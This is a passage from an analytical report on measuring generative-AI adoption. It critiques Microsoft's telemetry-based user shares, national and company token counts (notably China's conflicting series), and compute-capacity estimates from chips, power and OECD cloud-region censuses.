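The first term comes from people who let Windows send diagnostic data to Microsoft. The logs record whether they visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers keep only people with at least 90 minutes of use in a month. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this minimum applies to all the activity Microsoft tracks, not to time spent with AI. The minimum for AI use is therefore very low, and a single visit may be enough for someone to be counted as a user.

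In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data. Where a smaller share agree than the world average, Misra and colleagues blend the country's figure with the global one. Suppose 40% of the observed users in a country use AI, the global figure is 15%, and people there are half as likely as average to share data. The estimate is then the average of the two figures, 27.5%. If more people later agreed to share data, the estimate could rise to 40% without anyone using AI more.

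For the second term, the researchers estimate the number of PCs and tablets by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, then divide that estimate by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per head gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The "percentage with a desktop device" is therefore an index, and a country's value depends partly on how many devices other countries have.

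The last step adds phones. Misra and colleagues assume that the ratio of mobile to desktop use is the same for AI as for web traffic in general. They then subtract the people who use both, assuming that using AI on one device makes a person no more likely to use it on the other. If 20% of people use AI on desktop and 20% on mobile, the estimate is 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%. But if all the mobile users were also desktop users, the true share would be 20%. The researchers say the true overlap is probably larger than they assume and call the resulting overestimate slight, but in this example it could be as large as 16 percentage points. They also say the assumptions behind the mobile step are hard to validate.

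The worldwide share of working-age people who used AI was 15.1% in the first half of 2025. The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026), in its account of Microsoft's latest report, says the share had reached 18.8% by the second quarter of 2026, up one percentage point in three months, and that the United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%. A Chinese account, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), puts the United States 21st with 33.0% and gives averages of 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) wrongly described the new metric as "how many people use AI daily". Microsoft counts people who used AI during the reporting period, and a daily count would be much lower.

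Microsoft's estimate that 28.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025 looks low. The Real-Time Population Survey found in late 2025 that 41% of American workers use generative AI for work. Since a little over 70% of working-age Americans have a job, use at work alone would come to about 30% of them, and Microsoft's estimate is supposed to include private use too. Either the survey's figure is too high or the telemetry misses people. It could, for example, miss people who use AI only inside other programs, since Microsoft's indicator leaves out AI features built into office and business software, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026).

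The 2025 paper covers 147 economies but has separate estimates for only 111 of them. The rest get a regional average, so Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and Mali all have 8.71%. Data are also sparse for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Relying on one company's products affects estimates most in poor countries. Misra and colleagues divide the AI User Share by the share of people who are online and get 34% for Zambia and 33% for Pakistan, above the 26% for the whole United States. They conclude that lack of access holds these countries back more than lack of interest. But in a country where most people go online by phone, Windows users are likely to be office workers and students, who have more use for a chatbot than most people. The formula applies their rate of use to everyone with a phone, so it may overstate interest in AI.

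These biases matter less for trends within one country, as long as they stay constant. The data also arrive quickly. The telemetry showed China's jump from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, which a yearly survey would have reported much later. But Microsoft shortened the reporting period from six months to three at the beginning of 2026. This understates growth if the share includes everyone who used AI at any time in the period, but makes no difference if the share is an average of monthly shares, as Microsoft's three-month-average charts suggest.

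### What the AI companies publish

AI companies can see what their own users do, which Microsoft can't tell from visits to a website. The OpenAI studies by Chatterji and Johnston and their colleagues used the company's logs, so they could separate new customers from deeper use, and chat from agents. Anthropic's Economic Index, which began in 2025, uses Claude to sort samples of conversations by the occupational task they resemble, without researchers reading them. The results help show whether people use Claude for code or for letters, but they are mostly shares of Claude's use, so a government can't get the number of users from them.

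Outsiders can't re-sort the original conversations or check how a company removes duplicate accounts or automated traffic. They also can't tell whether a change in the shares comes from new habits or from customers moving to a competitor.

The only available check is to compare the published totals, which seem to conflict. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reported about 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Microsoft's estimates imply only about 650 million AI users outside China around then, even though they cover 19 services and a much longer period than a week. The comparison excludes China because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. Some people have two ChatGPT accounts and some users are over 64, which may explain the difference, but neither company publishes the data needed to settle the question.

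### Private copies, spare accounts and agents

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download and run them, and have no log of how they are used afterwards. Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who run a model for themselves, whom they consider too few to matter when the threshold is in the millions. Firms that run a model for their staff are in principle covered, but the insurer, with 300 users, would fall below a reporting threshold in the thousands. If 5,000 such firms each ran a model for 300 users, 1.5 million users would be missing from the total. Microsoft's telemetry would also miss them, because they would not be visiting a listed AI site.

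A person with five accounts usually counts as five users, but can also count as none. If N is set at 10 requests a month, someone who sends four from each account is not counted, despite sending 20 in all. A provider might link one person's accounts through a phone number or payment card. Linking them across providers would mean pooling personal data, and a government may reasonably prefer a somewhat inflated count. AI User Share is less affected, since five ChatGPT accounts on one computer still belong to one Windows user.

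An agent can also hold an account, and it will pass any plausible N within minutes. The API metric would rise by 75 if the insurer gave each of its 75 running instances a separate account, but by only one if they all ran under a single company account. Either way, 300 people at the insurer would be using AI. Reach is defined as a number of people, so the monthly file would need another column for accounts that no person logs in to. Providers could fill it in for accounts that customers register as agents, but an agent that signs in with its owner's password would still look like an unusually active person in the log.

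## Tokens processed

Providers also log the number of tokens processed for each request. The total reflects how heavily people use AI systems (the intensive margin), which a count of users leaves out. But it combines several kinds of token, and organisations that publish a total rarely disclose the share of each.

### What a total contains

Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the user's question, any attached documents, the provider's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The model keeps no memory of a chat between messages, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. Output tokens are what the model writes, and each one usually costs several times as much as an input token.

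Reasoning models write working notes before they answer, so a one-line answer may take thousands of reasoning tokens. Providers typically hide these notes or show a summary, but charge for them as output.

Providers can handle repeated text at very little cost by reusing stored results from the first time they processed it. These cached tokens often sell for about a tenth of the normal input price.

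Cached tokens matter most for agents. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step it rereads everything from earlier steps plus 2,000 new tokens of web pages, files and notes. It reads 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and 100,000 at step 50, for a total of 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million. Only 100,000 of those tokens are new, so a count that includes cached tokens would be about 25 times as large as one that leaves them out.

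### Why two models count the same text differently

A tokeniser is a program that cuts text into tokens, using only pieces from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Developers usually build the list by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs together in a large sample of text. Common words end up as one piece and rare words as several. The word "tokenisation" is two tokens if the vocabulary contains "token" and "isation", but three if it has only "token", "is" and "ation".

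The sample text also affects which languages need fewer tokens. 人民日报海外版 (2026), the overseas edition of the People's Daily, gives a rule of thumb of one to two tokens for a Chinese character and usually one for an English word. Such ratios vary by model. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its new tokeniser cut an example sentence in Gujarati from 145 tokens to 33, but the English version only from 27 to 24. In a token total, that change would look like a 77% fall in the use of AI in Gujarati. Each developer also sets its own rate for converting pictures, sound and video into tokens.

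### China's daily total

The National Data Administration, China's data policy agency, publishes the best-known national series. Its head, Liu Liehong, introduced an official Chinese word for token, *ciyuan*, in March 2026. He called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand", as Gordon (2026) reports in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*. The deputy head of the National Bureau of Statistics also quoted the series' March figure at an official briefing, according to TechNode (2026).

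| Period | Tokens per day in China | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 billion | National Data Administration |
| Early 2025 | over 1 trillion | the same |
| June 2025 | over 30 trillion | the same |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | the same |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | the same |
| June 2026 | over 175 trillion | CCID, a state research institute |
| June 2026 | about 500 trillion | CAICT, another state research institute |

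The March figure comes to about 100,000 tokens a day for each person in China, or roughly 75,000 English words. That many tokens cost little. China Telecom sells 10 million tokens a month for 9.9 yuan, according to 人民日报海外版, and the average person's share would use less than a third of that allowance.

Liu said the rise showed that China's AI sector had become much more competitive, according to Yicai Global's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* (2026). He also called token use a key indicator of how well the industry can create value, according to CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026). But at a data-industry conference in August, several guests, including Wei Tao, a vice-president of the payments company Ant Group, said that token volume is not the same as business value. They also complained that there was no common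 standard for metering and pricing tokens, 向 and 高 (2026) write in *财经聚焦丨"词元"何以成数博会热词*. Liu seems to accept the complaint about standards. On 20 November 2026, when his agency had been publishing totals for more than a year, he promised better standards for metering, billing and quality-testing tokens, according to 第一财经's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026).

### Who is in the Chinese total

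The agency published the 2025 figures in its yearly report on data resources, which is based on a survey. 国家数据局's *全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025) sets the survey's rules and limits it to mainland China. Technology companies must take part if their main business brings in at least 20 million yuan a year and they spend at least 10% of that on developing data technology and products. Companies in other industries take part if they have revenue of at least 100 million yuan and their own data centre or private cloud. Government bodies, banks and laboratories also report.

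These rules don't explain where the token figures come from. On the forms, technology companies report how many general-purpose models they have and how many times a week people use them, but not how many tokens the models process. The survey is also annual, but the agency has published token figures for June and March. It probably gets them directly from the large AI companies. The announcements don't specify whether the total includes cached tokens, AI companies' own use, or foreign customers' use of Chinese models.

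The annual total is also hard to reconcile with the daily figures. CnTechPost reports about 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025, but linear interpolation between the official daily figures for the start, middle and end of the year gives only about 15 quadrillion. To reach 21.1 quadrillion, daily use would have had to jump almost to its December level in July and stay there. That may have happened, or the annual total may cover more than the daily figures do.

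The two figures for June 2026 are even harder to reconcile. On 27 August the state broadcaster CCTV reported more than 500 trillion tokens a day without naming a source, according to 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*. CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, published about the same number in October. Eight days later CCID, also under that ministry, put the figure at over 175 trillion (吴, 2026, *最新报告显示我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量*). CCTV was still using 500 trillion in mid-November, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026).

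The lower figure fits the official series, since it implies growth of 25% in the three months after March, against 40% in the three months before. The higher one implies that use more than tripled from March to June. CAICT's report put June at nearly four times December, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a short AI-written news item. That puts CAICT's December figure at a little over 125 trillion, not far above the official 100 trillion. The two counts therefore nearly agreed in December but differed almost threefold by June. A fixed difference in coverage, such as leaving out small providers, would not widen the gap so fast. My best guess is that the counts differ in how they treat something that grew very quickly over those months. Agents' re-reading of cached text is an obvious candidate, but neither institute's figure comes with the definition needed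 to check.

### Company totals

Google said in May 2025 that it was processing more than 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year before. It reported monthly totals of 980 trillion in July and 1.3 quadrillion, or about 43 trillion a day, in October. These totals cover Google's own products as well as sales to developers, so they presumably include the AI summaries above search results, which an ordinary search can trigger without the user having decided to use AI.

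Other published counts cover a single model or marketplace. TechNode reports that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 handled 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, which mostly shows how quickly customers move to a new model. The Chinese press often cites OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. *Thousand-fold surge in two years* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Chinese models took the top six places there in one week around the start of April 2026, with 12.27 trillion tokens. That is under 2 trillion a day, or a little over 1% of China's official total for March, so the ranking is weak evidence about AI use as a whole.

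### Do tokens measure intensity?

The argument for counting tokens has four premises. Every use of a generative model consumes tokens, so the count includes every use. People who use AI more consume more tokens. A token represents about the same amount of use everywhere, so adding tokens from different places gives a meaningful total. And because tokens are counted for billing, nobody has a reason to distort the count.

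Token counts miss less than surveys do, but like user counts, they leave out open-weight models that firms run on their own machines. They also leave out spam filters and machine vision in factories, because these are not generative models and nobody bills for them in tokens.

Token counts track use only if the technology stays the same. They track it fairly well for one person using one chatbot. But total tokens are the number of users times tasks per user times tokens per task, and tokens per task have risen enormously. Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, says in Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026) that an agent planning a three-day business trip, including flights, hotels and meals, may use 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a chatbot asked how to get from Beijing to Shanghai. Reasoning models also use more tokens in ordinary chats,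 because they generate pages of hidden notes to answer the same question.

Planning a trip is a bigger task than listing trains and ought to count for more, so some of the growth in tokens per task is real growth in use. But the number of tokens is not a reliable measure of task size. An agent that fails and tries again uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time, and a better model may do the same job with fewer.

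Tokens also differ in worth. CAICT found that typical foreign models released in 2026 cost about 117.8 yuan on a normalised scale, against 13.46 yuan for Chinese models, according to 金融界. Zheng compares American tokens to sports cars and Chinese ones to buses. He judges quality by speed, capacity to serve many users at once, and security, which have little to do with whether an answer is useful. A token's worth also depends on what it is used for. A hotel that hands its room pricing to an agent can use several hundred thousand tokens a day, 向 and 高 report, enough for dozens of student essays by The Star's estimate.

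Billing discourages waste when the people using tokens also pay for them, but employees don't pay for theirs. Amazon and Meta both dropped their internal rankings of token use in 2026, Meta in April, soon after journalists wrote about its ranking. The quantities were large enough to matter for a national statistic. Meta's 60 trillion tokens in 30 days come to 2 trillion a day, as much as 20 million people would use at China's average for March. Ten companies using that much would have added 14% to the Chinese total.

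AI companies have their own reasons to want high token counts. Gordon reports that in 2026 Alibaba reorganised its AI business into a unit called Alibaba Token Hub, with the mission to "create tokens, deliver tokens and apply tokens". A company that wants to look large can include cached tokens or its own internal use in its total without lying.

### Discounting repeated prompts

Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, propose a partial remedy for gaming. The researchers work at G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and designed their measure for use inside organisations. Each prompt gets a novelty weight:

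novelty weight = 1 − (similarity to the most similar recent prompt)

Each prompt's tokens count in proportion to its weight, which is 1 minus its similarity to earlier prompts. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. If an employee sends the same prompt 20 times and each run uses 10,000 tokens, the raw total is 200,000, but the weighted total is 10,000 because only the first run counts. If the employee changes the wording a little each time, so that the similarity is 0.9, the weighted total is 10,000 + 19 × 1,000 = 29,000.

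Novelty weighting would catch the simplest kind of gaming, but it would also penalise much ordinary automation. An insurer that uses AI to process thousands of nearly identical claims is using it intensively, yet most of that work would be discounted. The measure also requires someone to compare the content of prompts. An employer might do this for its own staff, but few customers would want a provider to do it for the government. Rajah and colleagues tested the measure only on invented data.

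### The Brookings index

Brookings has the most developed proposal for an official US token statistic, a Generative AI Intensity Index. It credits the idea to the policy group SeedAI. AI providers would add up their metered usage, remove anything that identifies a customer, and report totals by industry and region. Firms would not have to fill in any forms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would specify how to measure tokens and protect privacy.

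The index would combine this feed with slower surveys, including Gallup's quarterly polls of workers. Brookings compares the index to GDPNow, the Atlanta Federal Reserve's running estimate of economic growth, which becomes more accurate as data come in. Brookings suggests several uses for the index, including planning electricity supply and warning of changes in the demand for labour.

Sorting usage by industry would have the same problem as counting users through an API. Lawyers' use of a research tool built on someone else's model would count as use by the software industry, unless the standards required the tool's maker to pass on its customers' industries.

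The index would convert all usage into a common unit, "normalized token equivalents", so that usage of text models and image generators can be added together. Brookings gives no formula for the conversion. Any formula would need weights, and different weights can produce very different growth rates from the same data.

### One set of tokens, several growth rates

Suppose a country uses two models. People ask the chat model short questions that use 1,000 tokens each, and they give the agent model longer jobs that use 100,000 tokens each. In January the chat model processes 100 billion tokens a day and the agent model 10 billion. By December the chat model processes 200 billion a day and the agent model 240 billion.

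The chat model costs $1 per million tokens and the agent model costs $10. The agent model uses three times as much compute per token. These prices and the compute per token stay the same through the year.

| Weighting | January (per day) | December (per day) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw tokens) | 110 billion | 440 billion | 4-fold |
| Price | $200,000 | $2.6 million | 13-fold |
| Compute (one chat token = 1) | 130 billion | 920 billion | 7-fold |
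| Tasks completed | 100.1 million | 202.4 million | 2-fold |

Price weighting gives the fastest growth because use of the expensive model grew fastest. Agents add little to the task count, since 2.4 million agent jobs are few beside 200 million questions.

Counting tasks this way undercounts the work agents do, because a job that takes an agent half an hour probably does more than a one-line answer. If each agent job counts as much as 100 questions, the total rises from 110 million in January to 440 million in December. That is the same 4-fold growth as for raw tokens, because an agent job uses 100 times as many tokens as a question. Using a raw token total to measure work done therefore assumes that a task that uses 100 times the tokens is worth 100 times as much.

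Each weighting also has a practical difficulty. Prices are the easiest to find, but companies change them for commercial reasons, so an index has to hold them fixed or adjust them for quality. Otherwise, a price cut will look like a fall in use. Most AI companies keep compute per token secret. Tasks completed come closest to what governments want to know, but when an agent stops, the provider often can't tell whether it succeeded. If providers reported new input, cached input, reasoning and other output separately for each model, statisticians could at least apply several weightings and publish the range.

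### Does token use outgrow its value?

Brookings argues that if productivity growth stays low while the index shows heavy use, the benefits may be appearing in ways that GDP doesn't capture. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if many of the tokens were wasted. The index can't distinguish between the two explanations, so finding out how much benefit tokens produce requires separate evidence.

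That evidence is thin. 欧阳 and 黄 (2026), in *词元(Token)经济的内涵特征、基本规律与发展策略*, argue that lower costs lead to lower prices, which raise demand and spread fixed costs over more tokens, so that returns grow much faster than inputs. This argument is about supplying tokens, and it can be true even if customers get less and less value from each one. They also find that the value users get per token differs sharply between uses, so the average can fall because low-value uses grow faster.

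Prices offer some indirect evidence that value has kept up. The price of Chinese models on CAICT's normalised scale rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, 金融界 reports, while use nearly quadrupled by CAICT's count. Customers getting little from their tokens would not normally buy far more at twice the price. But a shortage of computing capacity may explain part of the price rise, and an average of list prices leaves out free use and use by a company's own staff. American employers were cutting back on token use by July.

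Rajah and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 with different results. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers took up chatbots quickly and reported being more productive, but that their wages and recorded hours hardly changed in the short run. Fang and colleagues ran field experiments in online retail and found that generative AI raised sales and the share of visitors who bought something. Neither result is about tokens, but the retail design could be adapted to study them by randomly assigning teams different token budgets and comparing each team's sales or settled claims.

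## Computing capacity

Outsiders can't check token totals, so the rival figures for China are hard to reconcile. Chips are easier to count because few companies make them, and the largest data centers are hard to hide and need large power connections. But capacity is the amount of AI that could run, and two countries with the same capacity can use very different amounts.

### Four quantities called compute

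People use the word "compute" for four quantities. One is the number of operations used to train a model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4. Some laws set thresholds based on training operations, but this number can't measure spread, because it would be the same whether ten people used Grok 4 or a billion did.

Multiplying the stock of installed chips by the speed of each chip gives the operations per second available. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them can do 10²⁰. At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 58 days. Real training takes longer because chips rarely run at peak speed.

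Suppose a company finishes training a model on its 100,000 chips and then uses them to serve customers. As customers arrive, the operations used for inference rise, while the operations used to train the model, the number of chips and the operations available per second stay the same. Of these four quantities, only inference operations measure use, and they are recorded only in the company's own logs.

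### Adding up different chips

A new chip can do many times the work of an old one, so analysts convert them all into a reference chip, usually the H100:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, which are now common in inference. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

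The H100-equivalent is based on the calculation speeds in chips' specification sheets. It ignores how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, which matters because chips often wait for data during inference.

### From chips to tokens

To convert chips into tokens, one has to choose a model and a typical request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) does this for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the rack handles B requests at once.

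The rack has to do calculations and move data in and out of memory. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a batch of requests takes.

The calculations take about 1 millisecond per request to read the prompt and 0.5 milliseconds to write the answer, or about 1.5 × B milliseconds for a batch of B requests.

Moving the data takes a large fixed amount of time. For every token it writes, the rack must read all the model's weights from memory. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the memory moves 576 terabytes a second, so each read takes 0.87 milliseconds. Reading the weights for a 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 870 milliseconds, however many requests share the rack. Each request adds about 0.5 milliseconds for its own stored text, so B requests take 870 + 0.5 × B milliseconds in all.

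With few requests, the rack spends most of its time moving weights. Adding requests shares that time among more of them, until the calculations take as long as moving the weights. This happens at B = 870, when both take about 1.3 seconds. The rack then writes 870 × 1,000 tokens every 1.3 seconds, or about 670,000 a second. Larger batches don't raise this rate, because the calculations are now the bottleneck.

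Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and estimated that chips in practice reach about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. It estimates that a rack produces 400,000 output tokens per second, after also allowing for a common method of guessing several tokens ahead.

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. At 400,000 tokens a second each, they could together produce 10.8 billion tokens a second. Another 21,000 racks with the faster GB300 chip bring the total to about 20 billion. The two types of rack made up around 40% of the world's AI capacity.

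Token output depends heavily on the length of the request. With 25,000 input tokens per request, the same chips could generate 6 billion tokens a second. With 128,000, which is closer to what a busy agent reads, they could generate only 500 million. So a government that knew how many chips a country had would still know its potential token output only to within a factor of 40, even if everyone used the same model.

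This range is too wide to settle the argument over China's token total. If China has a tenth of the world's capacity, and its chips perform as well as Nvidia's, they could have read and written between about 1.4 and 3.9 quadrillion tokens a day at the end of 2025. Both estimates for June 2026, 175 trillion and 500 trillion, are far below that.

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. The choice of unit also greatly affects measured growth. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

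### How much there is, and whose it is

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates their output from financial reports, company statements, press reports and analysts' figures. It is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed the most, and least confident about Amazon. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held, the total would have reached roughly 33 million by mid-2026.

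Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 very large sites had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the compute deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million, which is higher than the first estimate. But some of the sites are still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips not yet installed, which would make 44 million too high.

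The world's chips can be divided up by owner, location or user:

| Basis | Estimated share of the world's AI compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle: 71% | end of 2025 |
| Location | United States: 72%; China: about 10% | chips since 2022 |
| User | Five leading AI developers: under half | end of 2025 |

The ownership share was 63% at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in ownership figures because they rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, counts chips under the developers who use them. By this count, at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI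 division 0.6 million. The estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more than OpenAI.

The location shares come from customs records, which governments already hold. Federal Reserve staff track monthly imports of AI-related goods and treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little. Epoch AI's ownership estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China.

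### Chips that serve nobody

Many of the chips companies have bought are not running, and many that are running are not used to answer users. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The rest were in transit or waiting for installation, and some may also have been waiting for electricity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to the investor Tunguz.

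OpenAI used about 1.7 million of those in operation. It spent roughly half its compute in 2025 on research and training, which leaves about 0.9 million for inference. OpenAI therefore served around a billion people with about 5% to 7% of the world's running AI capacity. The true share is a little higher, since these figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers.

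Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to this work. A regulator might have good reasons to count it as AI, but someone scrolling through Instagram would probably not say they were using AI.

Capacity can also grow more slowly than use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and request length, while token use has been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. This can continue for a while because companies have spare capacity and can switch users to smaller models. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If a company can do the same job with a tenth of the operations, it can serve ten times as many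 customers without buying more chips, so its measured capacity will not change.

### Electricity as a proxy

A government that can't count chips can often measure power. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI converted this into H100-equivalents by estimating which chips OpenAI was using each year:

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
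|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | about 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | about 640,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | about 900,000 |

OpenAI's power rose about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while its compute rose faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Estimating its 2025 compute from its power, using the 2023 ratio of compute to power, would have given about 1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.7 million.

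The error from using power supply as a measure is larger for tokens. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks produce up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as its GB300 racks when running coding agents. Nvidia measured its own product on work that suits it, so the average gain will be smaller. But even a fivefold gain would let a data centre multiply its output with the same power supply.

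Power figures can also measure different things. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling need electricity too. The 1.9 gigawatts is the most that OpenAI's sites can draw, and they will use less whenever chips are idle.

Official statistics on data-centre electricity exist in a few places. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found from meter readings that data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. Since 2024 the EU has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use every year. Both sources include data centres that store photographs or process payments, and neither separates out AI. The Irish share had been rising for years before ChatGPT existed, and Ireland's data centres serve customers across Europe, so the 22%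 is little help in estimating how many Irish people use AI.

### The OECD's count of cloud regions

In 2023 the OECD wrote in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. It then worked with Oxford researchers on a way to measure that capacity using only public information.

The method began with an October 2023 census in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list their cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centres. Customers can see which chips each region offers. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 economies, and most countries had none. In 30 of those economies, 101 regions offered at least one of the Nvidia chips they were looking for. They left out custom chips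 such as Google's TPUs.

An updated census counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The OECD has since automated the collection and now counts availability zones, which are smaller units within a region. It sorts the zones into tiers by the best chip each one offers. The top tier is for chips that can train models as well as run them, from Nvidia's 2020 A100 to the far faster B300.

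A zone with one top-tier chip therefore counts the same as a zone with 100,000. The OECD acknowledges that the method shows whether a chip is available but not how many there are. Cloud companies treat these numbers as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would provide them.

Counting regions with AI chips can hide large differences in computing capacity between countries. In the 2023 census, China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22. In the update, the EU had 27, the United States 26 and China 22. But Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The experts interviewed also generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

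The OECD's count also covers only the public cloud, where anyone can rent computing capacity. Its paper *The geography of AI compute* explains that there is often too little public information about private clusters and government facilities to include them. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but had no cloud business, so the OECD's method would have missed all of it.

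The count is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it doesn't depend on companies' cooperation. It can show whether a university can rent an advanced chip located in its own country, but it is a poor measure of how much computing capacity that country has.

### Chip quotas, January to May 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that limited most countries' AI capacity by restricting their purchases of advanced chips. The rule let eighteen close allies buy as many chips as they liked, continued to bar sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, and set quotas for the remaining countries, about 120 in all.

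The rule's unit was total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. That was about an eighth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. Governments that signed a security agreement with the United States could double their quota.

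The quota limited new exports, so it was a poor measure of a country's capacity. It didn't include chips already in the country. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, didn't count towards it, and cloud companies that met American security standards could install chips under separate limits. A country that had used up its quota could therefore have several times that much capacity. The quota also didn't vary with population. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same quota as Malta, with about half a million.

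On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. These objections were to limiting exports at all, or to ranking friendly countries, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether chip counts are good statistics.

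### A country with no AI chips

Zambia was not among the 39 economies with a cloud region in 2023, and in the updated census South Africa was the only African country with AI chips in the public cloud. Yet Misra and colleagues estimate that 34% of Zambians who are online use AI. That estimate may be too high, but even if the true share is a third of that, Zambia has many AI users despite scoring zero in the OECD's count.

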